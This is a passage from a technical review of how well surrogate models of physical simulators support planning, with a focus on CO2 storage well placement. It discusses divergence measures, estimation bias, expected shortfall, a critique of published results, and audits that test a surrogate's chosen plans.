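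TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Every event about returns, such as "the return is below 5", is also an event about trajectories, because it corresponds to the set of trajectories with such a return. The TV between trajectory distributions is therefore at least as large as the TV between return distributions. The same is true of KL and JS, because the return can be calculated from the trajectory and so can't contain more information about which model produced the run.

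Ahmed and Khalil bound the total variation distance between trajectory distributions by the sum of single-step errors, and therefore also bound the distance between return distributions.

A small divergence between trajectories limits the difference in returns, but trajectories can differ greatly while returns are identical. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* uses the example of a television showing static in the background. A surrogate that ignores the static has a high trajectory KL but predicts every policy's value exactly. In the extreme case, a deterministic surrogate of a continuous process has a trajectory TV of practically 1.

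The Wasserstein distance is more useful for such surrogates, but processing the outcomes *can* increase it. Converting megatonnes into dollars at 50 million dollars per megatonne turns a distance of 1 into 50 million. If the return changes by at most K per unit of distance between trajectories, the Wasserstein distance between returns is at most K times that between trajectories. No such K exists if the reward jumps. For example, if a fault opens at a certain pressure and subtracts 10 points from the reward, an arbitrarily small pressure error can change the return by 10 points.

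The data-processing inequality also requires that both sets of data go through the same processing. When a surrogate and the simulator run the same policy, the return is calculated the same way for both. Policies planned on two different surrogates break this condition, because the returns then also depend on the planner, which can choose a different policy after a tiny change in its input.

In the example with two well sites, the planner drills in the west if its surrogate gives the leak a probability below about 0.335, and otherwise in the east. Suppose one surrogate gives 0.33 and another 0.34. Their predicted return distributions for the western well have a TV of 0.01 and a JS of about 0.00006. But the planner drills in the west with the first surrogate and in the east with the second. In the simulator, the western well returns 10.84 or 2.74, and the eastern well always returns 8.13.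 These returns have no value in common, so their JS is 0.693, more than ten thousand times as large, even though the loss is only 0.53 points.

The data-processing inequality gives no useful bound when planning is the processing step and the surrogate is its input. Two surrogates with different parameters are perfectly distinguishable, so their JS is already at its maximum of 0.693 before planning begins, and the inequality only limits the JS of the returns to that same maximum. Therefore, no divergence between two surrogates' predictions, however small, can guarantee that their plans will have similar outcomes. Such a guarantee needs information about the alternative plans, such as that the best plan leads the others by more than twice the largest value gap.

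### Estimates from few runs

The formulas require P and Q, but in practice an analyst has only a sample of runs from each. To compute TV, KL or JS from these samples, the analyst usually sorts the returns into bins and uses the share of runs in each bin as its probability. The result depends heavily on bin width.

Suppose each of two plans has ten simulator runs. With very narrow bins, each return falls into its own bin, so the two samples share none. TV is then 1 and JS is 0.693, even if the plans have the same distribution. If the returns are spread evenly over 1,000 bins, the two samples share no bin about 90 percent of the time. With a single bin wide enough to hold every return, both divergences are zero however much the plans' returns differ. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) describes the same trade-off for a related divergence,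 where too few bins lose structure in the data and too many increase the estimation noise.

More runs reduce this bias but don't remove it. When P and Q are close, JS is roughly ⅛ Σ (p − q)²/p. *Denoising Diffusion Monte Carlo Electron Densities with Physically Informed Variance Stabilization* (2026) studies two noisy histograms of the same distribution, in which the estimated probability of each bin has a variance of p/N for N samples. The squared difference between two such estimates averages 2p/N, so each bin adds about 1/(4N) to JS. With K bins the total is

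average JS between two samples from the same distribution ≈ K/(4N)

For 20 bins and 1,000 runs per plan, the bias is 0.005, more than the 0.0035 that the rare disaster produces. The formula holds only if each bin contains many runs. *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts* (2023) derives a similar bias for word counts. That bias depends on the sample size and on how many different words appear.

KL is even harder to estimate, because a single bin that is empty in Q but not in P makes it infinite. A common fix is to add a little probability to every bin, but the result then depends on how much is added. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) used JS instead of KL to avoid this arbitrary choice, and found that KL estimates usually varied more than JS estimates.

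*Smoothing* replaces each return with a narrow bell curve, so the curves of nearby returns overlap even if the returns are not equal. The width of the curve plays the same role as the bin width. If the returns of 100 and 99 become normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.1, JS stays at 0.69. With a standard deviation of 1 it is 0.11, and with 10 it is 0.001. The JS of the plan with the rare disaster remains at 0.0035 at all three widths, because its two outcomes are 10,100 points apart. With a width of 10, the plan with the disaster correctly gets the higher JS, but the value is still so small that the disaster looks minor.

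*The Representation Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2023) reports similar behaviour for a related estimator. With few samples, the estimate rises to ln 2 as the width shrinks, especially when the data have many dimensions, while a large width makes different distributions harder to tell apart. A smoothed JS value therefore means little without its width. A sensible width is the smallest difference in return that matters to the decision.

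The Wasserstein distance needs neither bins nor smoothing. For two samples of equal size, the analyst sorts the returns in each, pairs them by rank, and averages the absolute differences within the pairs. This estimate is also too high when the distributions are the same. For two samples of ten runs from the same normal distribution, it averages at least 0.36 standard deviations, because the sample means differ by that much on average.

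### Permutation tests and intervals

A *permutation test* shows whether a divergence is larger than chance would produce. The analyst pools the twenty returns, splits them at random into two groups of ten, computes the divergence between the groups, and repeats this many times. The *p-value* is the share of random splits with a divergence at least as large as the observed one. Twenty returns can be split into two labelled groups of ten in 184,756 ways. If every return of one plan is higher than every return of the other, only two of these splits give a Wasserstein distance as large as the observed one, so the p-value is about 0.00001.

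The test corrects for the bias because the random divisions have it too. With very narrow bins, every division of twenty different returns has a JS of 0.693. The p-value is then 1, so this JS is no evidence of a difference.

If both plans run on the same ten geological models, each random division should only swap returns from the same model. This removes the variation between geologies from the comparison, which matters because that variation can be much larger than the difference between the plans. Ten pairs allow 1,024 combinations of swaps, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.002.

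The analyst needs an interval to judge how large the difference is, because a low p-value doesn't show that it is large. The interval often comes from the *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws ten outcomes with replacement from the original ten and recomputes the divergence each time. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* uses the bootstrap to correct the bias of JS and estimate its error, and notes that this works because JS is always finite.

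The bootstrap can also give false certainty. If two samples share no bin, neither will any of their resamples, so the interval for JS runs from 0.693 to 0.693. Missing a rare event can instead make the estimate too low. Ten runs of the plan with a 1 percent chance of disaster include no disaster about 90 percent of the time. All ten returns are then 100, every divergence from the safe plan is estimated as zero, and the bootstrap interval runs from zero to zero. A binomial calculation better reflects the uncertainty, since ten runs without a disaster are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a disaster probability of up to 26 percent.

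### Expected shortfall

Even a perfectly estimated divergence doesn't show which plan is better. For example, a safe plan always returns 100, and a risky plan returns 100 with probability 0.99 and −10,000 otherwise. A third plan, which returns 100 with probability 0.99 and 10,200 otherwise, has the same TV, JS and Wasserstein distance from the safe plan as the risky plan does. Their expected returns, 201 for the third plan and −1 for the risky one, show which of the two is better. But plans with different risks can have the same expected return and the same Wasserstein distance from the safe plan. A plan that always returns −1 has the same expected return as the risky plan, and both are 101 points from the safe plan in Wasserstein distance.

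*Expected shortfall* measures this risk. It is the average return over the worst share α of runs, often the worst 5 percent. For the plan with the rare disaster, the worst 5 percent consist of the 1 percent that return −10,000 and another 4 percent that return 100, so

expected shortfall = [0.01 × (−10,000) + 0.04 × 100] / 0.05 = −1,920

The expected shortfall is −1 for the plan that always returns −1 and 100 for the plan with the rare windfall. For carbon storage, the same calculation applied to the leaked mass gives the average leak in the worst 5 percent of runs, which a regulator may care about more than the average over all runs.

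The Wasserstein distance W also bounds the difference in expected shortfall. W is the average gap between the two distributions when the outcomes of each are sorted from worst to best. Even if the whole gap falls within the worst fraction α of outcomes, the expected shortfalls differ by at most W/α. For the plan with the rare disaster, this bound is 101/0.05 = 2,020 points, which is exactly the difference between the two expected shortfalls, 100 and −1,920. JS gives no comparable bound unless the range of returns is known.

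Expected shortfall cannot replace the other measures, because it depends only on the runs in the tail. At the western well, the worst 5 percent of runs all return 2.74 whether the probability of a leak is 0.3 or 0.4. A surrogate with the wrong leak probability therefore still gives the correct expected shortfall, even though its error makes the company drill at the wrong site.

Estimating the tail also takes many more runs than estimating the average. With ten runs, the worst 5 percent amounts to half a run, so the estimate is just the worst return in the sample. If a disaster occurs in 1 percent of runs, an analyst needs about 300 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, which takes 65 hours in sequence on a simulator that takes 13 minutes per run. The surrogate could produce 300 runs in seconds, but its training data may contain few disasters or none, so its tail is the part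 of the distribution that most needs checking in the simulator.

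## Carbon storage: a small accuracy gap and a large difference in return

The carbon storage study by Wang and colleagues reports the errors of two surrogates, the returns of the plans made with them, and the reward weights that connect the errors to the returns. Readers can use these to trace how a 1.3-megatonne increase in leak error can affect the return so much.

### Placing four wells in an unknown aquifer

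The aquifer is a grid of 80 by 80 columns, each eight blocks deep. The planner places a monitoring well and then three injection wells, which start in years 1, 11 and 21. Injection stops after 30 years, and the simulator follows the gas for another 500. The rock's porosity, which also sets its permeability, is known only from noisy measurements at the wells. The monitoring well also records gas saturation over time.

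The planner keeps a collection of porosity maps that agree with the measurements so far and updates the collection as new measurements arrive. To choose a location, a tree search called POMCPOW samples one of these maps, tries a well and possible later wells on it, and adds up the rewards. It does this 100 times per decision. With the published settings, the usual rule for adding options to such a tree lets the search try about 50 of the 6,400 columns for the first well, an average of two trials each.

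Every trial needs a flow calculation that takes the simulator minutes to hours. The surrogate is about a thousand times faster. One neural network predicts the gas saturation in every block over time, and a second turns these saturations into the masses of trapped, free and leaked gas. Wang and colleagues trained one such pair for the injection period and another for the centuries after it.

### Two versions of the surrogate

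They then compared a version trained on 12,000 data points with one trained on 1,700. The table gives each version's RMSE in megatonnes, and the last column shows the weaker version's extra error multiplied by the reward weight.

| Gas | Reward per megatonne | RMSE, 12,000 data | RMSE, 1,700 data | Extra error | Extra error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapped | +10 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 7 |
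| Free | −1 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Leaked | −1,000 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 1,300 |

It is unclear what one "datum" is. It may be a single time step, since the paper elsewhere gives 600 training samples for the mass networks, the post-injection networks predict 20 time steps per run, and 600 × 20 = 12,000. If this guess is right, the weaker version learned from only 85 runs.

Wang and colleagues tested the plans on ten porosity maps. They show the returns as two smoothed curves on an axis from −3,500 to 0, and the curve for the more accurate surrogate lies clearly further to the right, toward higher returns. They give no average for either curve. Their description of the problem implies that the simulator computed these returns, but they don't state this for the comparison. If each surrogate had scored its own plans, the gap between the curves would reflect differences in prediction error as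 well as better planning.

### How the reward magnifies a leak error

The two leak errors equal 3.9 and 6.1 percent of the roughly 59 megatonnes injected, but even small leaks have a large effect on the reward. The reward subtracts as much for one leaked megatonne as it adds for 100 trapped megatonnes, which is more gas than the project injects. A typical plan traps 31 megatonnes and leaves 27 free, for about 280 points, and a leak of 0.28 megatonnes cancels those points. The planner's task is therefore close to minimising leakage, so its decisions depend almost entirely on the quantity that the surrogate predicts worst.

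These weights can be checked against the paper's results. Wang and colleagues ran the planner with three kinds of observation and reported the masses and returns averaged over ten cases.

| Observations | Trapped | Free | Leaked | Weighted sum | Reported return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porosity at the wells only | 30.5 | 26.9 | 1.6 | −1,322 | −1,263 |
| With a monitoring well | 30.9 | 27.2 | 0.9 | −618 | −594 |
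| With seismic surveys | 30.4 | 27.8 | 0.8 | −524 | −476 |

The weighted sums are 24 to 59 points too low. Rounding the leak to a tenth of a megatonne can shift a sum by 50 points, and the discount factor of 0.99 can explain the rest if it applies once per decision. It is very unlikely to apply once per year, because a leak in year 300 would then count for only 5 percent of its weight and the returns would probably be much closer to zero.

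The weights are therefore consistent with the results, which depend mostly on leakage. Adding the monitoring well raised the return by 669 points. The leak fell by 0.7 megatonnes, worth 700 points before rounding and discounting, while the change in trapped gas was worth 4 points.

### Errors in the difference between two plans

The 1,300 points are extra error in a plan's predicted score, not a loss of return. An error shared by all plans would cancel when the planner compares them.

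Whether a surrogate ranks two plans correctly depends on how much its errors for them differ. Suppose leak errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation e, and the errors of any two plans have correlation ρ. The predicted difference between their leaks then has an error with standard deviation e√(2(1−ρ)). The table gives the chance that each surrogate ranks two plans in the wrong order, for independent errors and for ρ = 0.9.

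| True difference in leak | 1,700 data, ρ = 0 | 12,000 data, ρ = 0 | 1,700 data, ρ = 0.9 | 12,000 data, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megatonne | 42% | 38% | 27% | 17% |
| 2 megatonnes | 35% | 27% | 11% | 2.6% |
| 5 megatonnes | 16% | 6% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |

With independent errors, both surrogates are poor at telling apart plans whose leaks differ by 2 megatonnes, and the more accurate one is only slightly better. With strongly correlated errors, both are much more reliable, but the weaker surrogate picks the worse plan four times as often as the better one, although its RMSE is only 1.6 times as large. Each mistake lowers the return by 2,000 points, so the average loss per pair is about 214 points with the weaker surrogate and 52 with the better one. A small gap in accuracy can produce a much larger gap in return when most of the error cancels and the remaining error is about as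 large as the differences between plans.

Wang and colleagues don't report the correlation, so the table doesn't show which case applies. The surrogate's errors on good plans may also be smaller than the RMSE, because there is less room for error when a plan leaks almost nothing than when it leaks 20 megatonnes. The search tries wells on several porosity maps, so errors that vary from map to map partly average out, but errors tied to a location, such as a leak path that the surrogate always misses, remain.

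Even the weaker surrogate can distinguish plans that differ greatly. Over the ten cases, the planner's wells leaked 87 percent less than wells chosen by experts. If the planner's average was the 0.9 megatonnes in the table of observations, the experts' wells leaked about 7 megatonnes and returned roughly −6,600 points. The lowest plotted return for the weaker surrogate is about −3,500. By this estimate, planning with either surrogate was better than relying on the experts, and the extra accuracy mattered for choosing among plans that were already fairly good.

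### Thresholds and lopsided penalties

The same multiplication works for any reward that is a weighted sum of physical quantities. If quantity i has weight λᵢ and prediction error eᵢ, the error in the reward is Σ λᵢeᵢ. An accuracy target makes sense only for the weighted errors. For leakage to add no more error to the reward than trapped gas does, the better surrogate's leak error would have to fall from 2.3 to 0.011 megatonnes.

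A penalty that starts at a threshold is harder to plan around, because errors shared by all plans no longer cancel. In *Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization of Carbon Capture and Storage*, Fotias and Gaganis (2025) plan injection into an aquifer with an average pressure of 5,000 psi (pounds per square inch) and a safety limit of 9,000 psi. In an invented reward scheme, a plan earns 1 point for the gas stored with every 100 psi of extra pressure and loses 100 points if it exceeds the limit. The best plan stops exactly at the limit and earns 40 points.

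If the surrogate reads 90 psi too high for every plan, the planner stops at a true pressure of 8,910 psi and earns 39.1 points. If it reads 90 psi too low, the planner goes to 9,090 psi and ends with 40.9 − 100 = −59.1 points. The two surrogates have the same RMSE, about 1 percent of the limit, and both rank all plans correctly by pressure, but the first causes a regret of 0.9 points and the second 99.1. Such differences are likely in practice because the most profitable plans tend to lie right beside a threshold.

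### The reported Jensen–Shannon divergences

Wang and colleagues also describe the contrast with Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergences. The JS divergence between the two surrogates' error distributions is 0.0075 for trapped gas, 0.0126 for free gas and 0.0057 for leaked gas. They report a value of 42.2549 between the two distributions of returns, and they take the contrast as evidence that a small change in accuracy can have a large effect on returns.

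The last figure can't be a standard JS value because it exceeds the maximum, which is 0.693 nats or 1 bit. The formula can produce a figure that large only if the numbers used as probabilities, which should add up to 1, add up to at least 61 with natural logarithms or 42 with base-2 logarithms.

The figures for the errors also look odd, but these look too low. If the errors were normally distributed with mean zero and the reported RMSEs, JS would be about 0.04 to 0.05 nats for each of the three masses, three to eight times the published values. This comparison is rough because the RMSEs cover the whole period, while the error curves cover only its end.

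A single mistake could explain both oddities. If the calculation multiplied each JS by the spacing of its plotting grid, the result would be too large for returns, where the spacing is many units, and too small for masses, where it is a fraction of a megatonne. On a grid of 50 points, returns between −3,500 and 0 have a spacing of 70, and 42.25/70 is 0.60, a possible value. This is conjecture, because the paper doesn't give the formula it used, but the code repository it names could settle the question.

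Even a correct value would be a poor measure of the size of the effect. One kind of JS compares prediction errors and the other compares the outcomes of plans, so their ratio has no meaning. The averages of the two return distributions would be more informative than any divergence between them.

### What two surrogates and ten cases can show

The planner with the monitoring well had an average return of −594 with a standard error of 368, which implies a standard deviation of about 1,160 points between cases. If the plans made with the weaker surrogate vary as much, and the two sets of ten returns are treated as independent samples, the averages must differ by about 1,100 points, equivalent to 1.1 megatonnes of leakage, to be distinguishable at 95 percent confidence. Comparing the two plans map by map could reveal a smaller difference, but the paper doesn't list the individual returns. With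 only ten cases, one bad case also has a large effect on the average. A return of −3,500, which means a leak of about 3.8 megatonnes, lowers the average by 350 points on its own.

A second limitation is that there is only one surrogate at each level of accuracy, and testing more cases would not change that. Another training run on the same data might have produced better or worse plans with a similar RMSE. The surrogate with seven times as much data was probably also trained on more unusual well positions and more kinds of leak. Its better plans could come from this coverage, with the lower average error as a side effect. Comparing only two surrogates can't separate these explanations or show at what accuracy further improvement stops increasing the return.

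I find the direction of the result believable, given the reward weights, but its size is unknown. Wang and colleagues accept that a surrogate need not be perfect, but recommend checking any plan made with one in a higher-fidelity model before carrying it out. This conclusion doesn't depend on the size of the result.

### Where later studies score their plans

Most of the 2025 and 2026 subsurface planning studies considered here follow that advice at least in part. Dai and colleagues scored their surrogate-trained geothermal policy in the simulator and also show when the loss occurs. After 3,000 days, the policy had earned 5 percent less than the one trained in the simulator. Over the last 6,000 of the 12,000 days, it earned 28 percent less. They don't report what the surrogate predicted for the final policy, so the difference between its predicted return and its return in the simulator is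 unknown.

In each round of Bayesian optimisation, the surrogate is used to choose a few plans, the simulator scores them, and the results are added to the surrogate's training data. Fotias and Gaganis use this method for injection schedules with about 1,000 decision variables. *Inducing Permutation Invariant Priors in Bayesian Optimization for Carbon Capture and Storage* (2026) uses it to place wells in the Johansen formation, a prospective storage site, and simulates each candidate until 50 years after operations end. A plan that the surrogate overrates wastes a simulator run, but it can't be reported as a success because the simulator has also scored it.

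The most extensive test is in *Closed-Loop CO2 Storage Control With History-Based Reinforcement Learning and Latent Model-Based Adaptation* (Fotias and Gaganis, 2026). Its policies set the rates of eleven wells every two years for 40 years. Fotias and Gaganis trained policies partly on surrogates that predict a compressed state, and scored every policy in the simulator on a reservoir kept out of training. Under normal conditions, policies trained with four different surrogates built on the same compressed state had returns between 19.52 and 19.60, compared with 19.62 for a policy trained without a surrogate.

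They then changed the reservoir and gave each method 800 simulator steps to adapt.

| Change | Adapted with a surrogate | Adapted without one |
|---|---|---|
| One injection well fails | 17.7 | 11.6 |
| Gas leaks, with a penalty above a threshold | 10.6 | −5.6 |
| Flow between parts of the reservoir is blocked | 14.4 | 12.5 |

The choice of surrogate mattered far more in the leak scenario than under normal conditions, as expected with a threshold penalty. But the leak also changed how the gas moves, so the penalty may not be the only cause. The comparison somewhat favours the surrogates, because the middle column gives the best of several variants, selected by the same simulator score, while the last column gives a single method. Each score also comes from one test episode, and without repeated training runs we can't tell how much chance contributed.

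Han and Durlofsky have not yet used their surrogate for planning. They compared it with the simulator for three injection strategies in one geological model and found it accurate for each. They suggest searching for strategies that inject the full 100 megatonnes while leaving as little of the gas mobile as possible. Such a search would go beyond the strategies they tested, so the best strategy it found would need to be checked with the simulator.

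In *Brownian Bridge Augmented Surrogate Simulation and Injection Planning for Geological CO2 Storage* (AAAI-26), Bai, Chen and colleagues write that they ran injection plans in both the surrogate and the simulator, but they print only one set of scores and don't say which of the two produced it. Their method scores between 1.33 and 1.40 on all ten datasets, while the best competing method on each scores between 0.86 and 1.29. They also plot gas saturation and pressure from simulator runs of their method and one competitor, but give no scores for those runs.

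The source of the scores matters because the planner was trained to make the surrogate's predicted outcome match a high target. If the surrogate also produced the published scores, a plan could score well by exploiting the surrogate's errors, and the steady results across datasets might only mean that the planner had learned to match its target. If the simulator produced them, the same scores are strong evidence that the plans work. Reporting both scores for each plan would remove this ambiguity and also show the disappointment, which is how far the simulator's score falls below the surrogate's.

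## Tests of a surrogate that predict the quality of its plans

Anyone deciding whether to trust a surrogate's plan can measure four things before carrying it out. The table compares them for a pool of 100 candidate plans.

| Test | What it measures | Simulator runs |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out error | average accuracy on cases like the training data | none beyond the existing test runs |
| Rank correlation | whether J and Ĵ put the plans in the same order | 100, or fewer for a sample of plans |
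| Measured regret | how far the surrogate's choice falls short of the best plan in the pool | 100 |
| Top-pick check | how far the surrogate's choice falls short of its own prediction | 1 |

At 13 minutes per run, 100 simulator runs in sequence take about 22 hours. Measured regret is the most direct of the four tests, but it requires simulating the whole pool, so it is mainly useful for judging the other tests on small problems.

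### Held-out error

*A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared held-out error with planning success in a block-pushing task, PushT, and a doorway task, TwoRoom. Across all training runs, the rank correlation between error and success was 0.024. In PushT, three surrogates that differed only in their random seed had losses between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but their success rates ranged from 78 to 92 percent.

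A second, planner-based measure compares predicted and actual rollouts in the states that the planner's candidate actions reach. Its rank correlation with success was 0.62, higher than that of held-out error. The evidence for this advantage is thin because the published results list only twelve runs, which gives rough 95 percent intervals of 0.07 to 0.88 for the planner-based measure and −0.56 to 0.59 for held-out error. Choosing surrogates by the planner-based measure worked no better than choosing them by measured success.

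For surrogates that generate video, some quality scores can be higher when the predictions are worse. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people judge whether robot runs generated by a surrogate ended like the real ones. Background steadiness had a correlation of −0.45 with these judgements, because a surrogate that generates a still picture scores high even though it ignores everything the robot does. The consistency of the main objects had a correlation of 0.88.

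### Rank correlation over a set of policies

To compute a rank correlation, an analyst runs n policies in both models and ranks them by J and by Ĵ. If dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of policy i, and there are no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

For plans A, B and C, ρ is 1 for the surrogate that adds 5 to every prediction, 0.5 for the one that underrates A, and −0.5 for the one that overrates C. The surrogates' regrets are 0, 2 and 8, so ranking them by ρ gives the same order as ranking them by regret, unlike ranking them by mean absolute error.

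*PrimeSim* (2026) reports this test for two surrogates that generate video of a robot arm. Eight versions of a control network succeeded in 29 to 85 percent of 300 simulator runs. One surrogate ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 percentage points in the success rate. The other had a correlation of ρ = 0.90, but its largest errors were for the best versions. It predicted success rates of 67.0, 69.3 and 66.7 percent for the three versions that achieved 79, 82 and 85 percent, so it ranked the best version last of the three.

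A high ρ can hide such errors because ρ gives every position the same weight. Suppose a surrogate ranks 1,000 plans perfectly except that it puts the worst one first, so the planner picks that one. The worst plan moves 999 places and each of the others moves one, which gives ρ = 1 − 6/1,001 ≈ 0.994.

The *mean maximum rank violation* gives more weight to ranking mistakes between policies that differ more in J. For each policy, the analyst finds the largest difference in J between it and any policy that the surrogate places on the wrong side of it. The average of these differences is 0, 1.3 and 7.3 points for the three surrogates of A, B and C. If there are no ties, regret is at most n/2 times this average, because the largest differences for the best policy and the chosen one are each at least as large as the regret.

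*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) uses rank violation to assess a video surrogate, which ranked eight robot policies accurately but predicted success rates that were too low. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports an extreme case of such underestimation in a physics simulator. Three policies for stacking dishes succeeded in 100, 100 and 40 percent of real trials, but in 34, 64 and 0 percent of simulated ones. The rank violation is zero, so the predictions are good enough for choosing among the three policies, but they are too inaccurate for deciding whether the best one works well enough.

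Many of these tests use very few policies. *BWM* (2026) compares six surrogates on the same five policies and reports correlations from 0.483 to 0.986 between predicted and simulated success rates. With five policies, a correlation of 0.483 has an approximate 95 percent confidence interval from −0.70 to 0.96. *Beckmann World Models* (2026) calls its correlation over seven versions of one policy merely descriptive, and other correlations based on so few policies should be read the same way.

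A test's result also depends on the settings the surrogate runs with. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), several surrogates ranked two robot policies in the reverse of their real order when they generated video in only two sampling steps. A test should therefore use the same settings as the planner.

A test can also mislead because its policies may not resemble those the planner will produce. Ariq and Ahmad's surrogates ranked policies from the simulator well, but often misordered policies that had been trained further on the surrogate. In *PrimeSim*, by contrast, predictions stayed close to the simulator's results after a policy was trained on the surrogate for 200 steps. The policy's success rate in the simulator rose from 61.7 to 73.2 percent, while the predicted rate rose from 60.1 to 71.9 percent. The training was deliberately short, so the result doesn't show whether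 the agreement would hold in a longer search.

### Why random checks miss rare errors

A random check runs randomly drawn candidates in the simulator and counts how many the surrogate badly overrates. If the true share is 0.1 percent, a check of 100 candidates finds none of them 90 percent of the time. But a pool of 1,000 contains at least one with probability

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If the surrogate overestimates some candidates enough to rank them above all others, the planner picks one of them whenever the pool contains any. The planner is then more than 600 times as likely to make a bad choice as the surrogate is to make a bad prediction for a random candidate.

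Errors elsewhere in the ranking may do no harm. Ma and Zhao trained two linear surrogates on the same task with the same method. One overrated 24.7 percent of random candidates by more than the tolerance, and the other overrated 25.2 percent. When the surrogates chose from pools of 1,000, the first almost never picked an overrated candidate and the second almost always did. Neither testing them on random candidates nor knowing the training method is enough to distinguish the two.

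### The top-pick audit

Ma and Zhao, who also proved that a high R² can go with the worst possible choice, propose testing the choices themselves. Their audit starts with a fixed surrogate, a fixed source of candidates, a pool size N and a tolerance for overestimates. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a new pool of N candidates from the source.
2. Pick the candidate with the highest predicted value.
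3. Run only that candidate in the simulator, and record a failure if it falls short of its prediction by more than the tolerance.

Because the rounds are independent, the share of failures estimates how often future choices from the same source will fail. After T rounds without a failure, the failure rate is, with 95 percent confidence, at most 1 − 0.05^(1/T), or about 3/T. Establishing a limit of 1 percent therefore takes about 300 simulator runs, whatever the pool size. If the analyst checks random candidates instead, the same guarantee for pools of 100 requires showing that the surrogate overrates at most 0.01 percent of all candidates, which takes about 30,000 runs.

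This version of the audit covers disappointment but not regret, so a surrogate that underestimates all the best plans and is exact about the rest would pass it. To cover regret, Ma and Zhao run both the plan chosen using the surrogate and one fresh candidate from the same source in each round. They define q as the fraction of rounds in which the fresh candidate is better by more than a tolerance ε.

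If regret in a pool of N exceeds ε, some candidate in the pool beats the pick by more than ε. Removing that candidate would not change the pick, so it is in the same position as a fresh candidate facing a pool of N − 1. This happens with probability at most q for each of the N candidates, and therefore

probability that regret exceeds ε ≤ N · q

Because of the factor N, this audit needs many simulator runs. To show that regret exceeds ε in at most 10 percent of pools of 100, the audit must show that q is at most 0.1 percent. That requires 2,995 rounds without a failure, or 5,990 simulator runs, which would take 54 days at 13 minutes each.

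Even a surrogate with exact predictions can fail, because a new candidate is sometimes better than everything in the pool. In an artificial problem with several narrow, nearly equal peaks, the upper limit on such a surrogate's failure rate stayed at about 73 percent, although its regret is always zero.

### The lower bound on any audit

Ma and Zhao prove that every audit of regret takes an amount of work that grows with N/ρ, where ρ is the failure rate that the audit has to rule out. Suppose the surrogate gives low scores to half of all candidates. In the harmless case, every candidate is worth the same. In each harmful case, one small group within the low-scoring half is excellent, but the surrogate can pick from it only when the whole pool comes from that half.

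There are N/(4ρ) such groups, each large enough to raise the failure rate above ρ if it is the excellent one. The surrogate's scores don't show which group that might be, and each simulator run rules out at most one. An auditor who passes the harmless case at least half the time, and any harmful case at most 5 percent of the time, therefore needs at least 0.45 · N/(4ρ) runs on average.

For N = 100 and ρ = 10 percent, this lower bound is about 112 runs. The audit needs more than 50 times as many, so a better design could still save a lot of simulator time, though it could not change how the number of runs grows with the pool size.

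A guarantee about value takes far fewer simulations than one about regret. The analyst simulates the surrogate's picks from 120 pools of 100 candidates and takes the 12th lowest result as a floor. With 95 percent confidence, at most 20 percent of future picks will fall below it. In 16 test configurations, 4 to 15 percent did. Ma and Zhao also calculated a floor from 120 randomly chosen candidates, with the same nominal limit of 20 percent. Up to 99 percent of the surrogates' picks fell below that floor.

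### Results for 432 surrogates

Ma and Zhao compared how well different tests predict regret, using three design problems for which they knew the true value of every candidate. Two involve tuning a learning algorithm, with 1,152 and 576 possible settings, and the third involves choosing among 15,625 neural network designs. In these problems, training and scoring the actual model takes the place of running a simulator. For each problem, they fitted 72 surrogates to representative data and another 72 to biased data, which contained only candidates from the worse half.

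The table shows the rank correlation between each test's result and average regret in pools of 100, computed across the 72 surrogates. The random-pair test measures how often the surrogate ranks two random candidates in the wrong order when their values differ by more than ε.

| Problem and training data | Audit, many rounds | Audit, 120 rounds | Random pairs | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First tuning problem, representative | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
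| First tuning problem, biased | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Second tuning problem, representative | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Second tuning problem, biased | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Network designs, representative | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Network designs, biased | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

With many rounds, the audit comes close to measuring regret directly, so its correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 are high partly by construction. The column for 120 rounds is a fairer comparison, and the audit still has the highest correlation in every row there. R² predicts regret reasonably well for the tuning problems but poorly for the network designs. In the last row, the 95 percent interval for its correlation is 0.08 to 0.54, compared with 0.70 to 0.86 for the 120-round audit.

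These correlations cover surrogates of six types and three training set sizes, so the surrogates probably differ a lot in quality. A short audit may be much worse at telling two good surrogates apart. An estimate of q from 120 rounds is typically off by about 0.03, while the values of q in a related experiment on the network designs were between 0.04 and 0.15.

### When an audit expires

An audit result applies only to one trained surrogate and one source of candidates. It is no longer valid once the surrogate is retrained, as the two linear surrogates with opposite results suggest. It also becomes less reliable if the source changes. In the worst case, a shift of 1 percent of the candidates adds 100 percentage points to the failure rate for pools of 100 candidates.

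Actual losses were much smaller. When Ma and Zhao mixed more weak network designs into the pools, the share of picks below the floor first exceeded the guaranteed limit of 20 percent after about a fifth of the probability had moved, and reached 27 percent after 39 percent had moved. Repeating the audit with the new source, which again took 120 runs, restored the guarantee in all 48 cases. But a company may not notice that its candidates have changed.

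The audit also assumes many separate choices of the same kind. A company that plans a single storage site gains little from knowing the average failure rate, and would do better to run its chosen plan and a few competitors in the simulator. When a planner searches in rounds, its later candidates depend on the surrogate's earlier scores. The audit for overestimates still works if each round of the audit repeats the whole search from a new random start and checks the final plan. The proof for regret doesn't apply, because it needs candidates drawn independently from one source.

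All of Ma and Zhao's experiments used problems with known answers. The audit works without known answers, but then nobody can check how far its limit on regret is above the true failure rate.

### Long sequential plans

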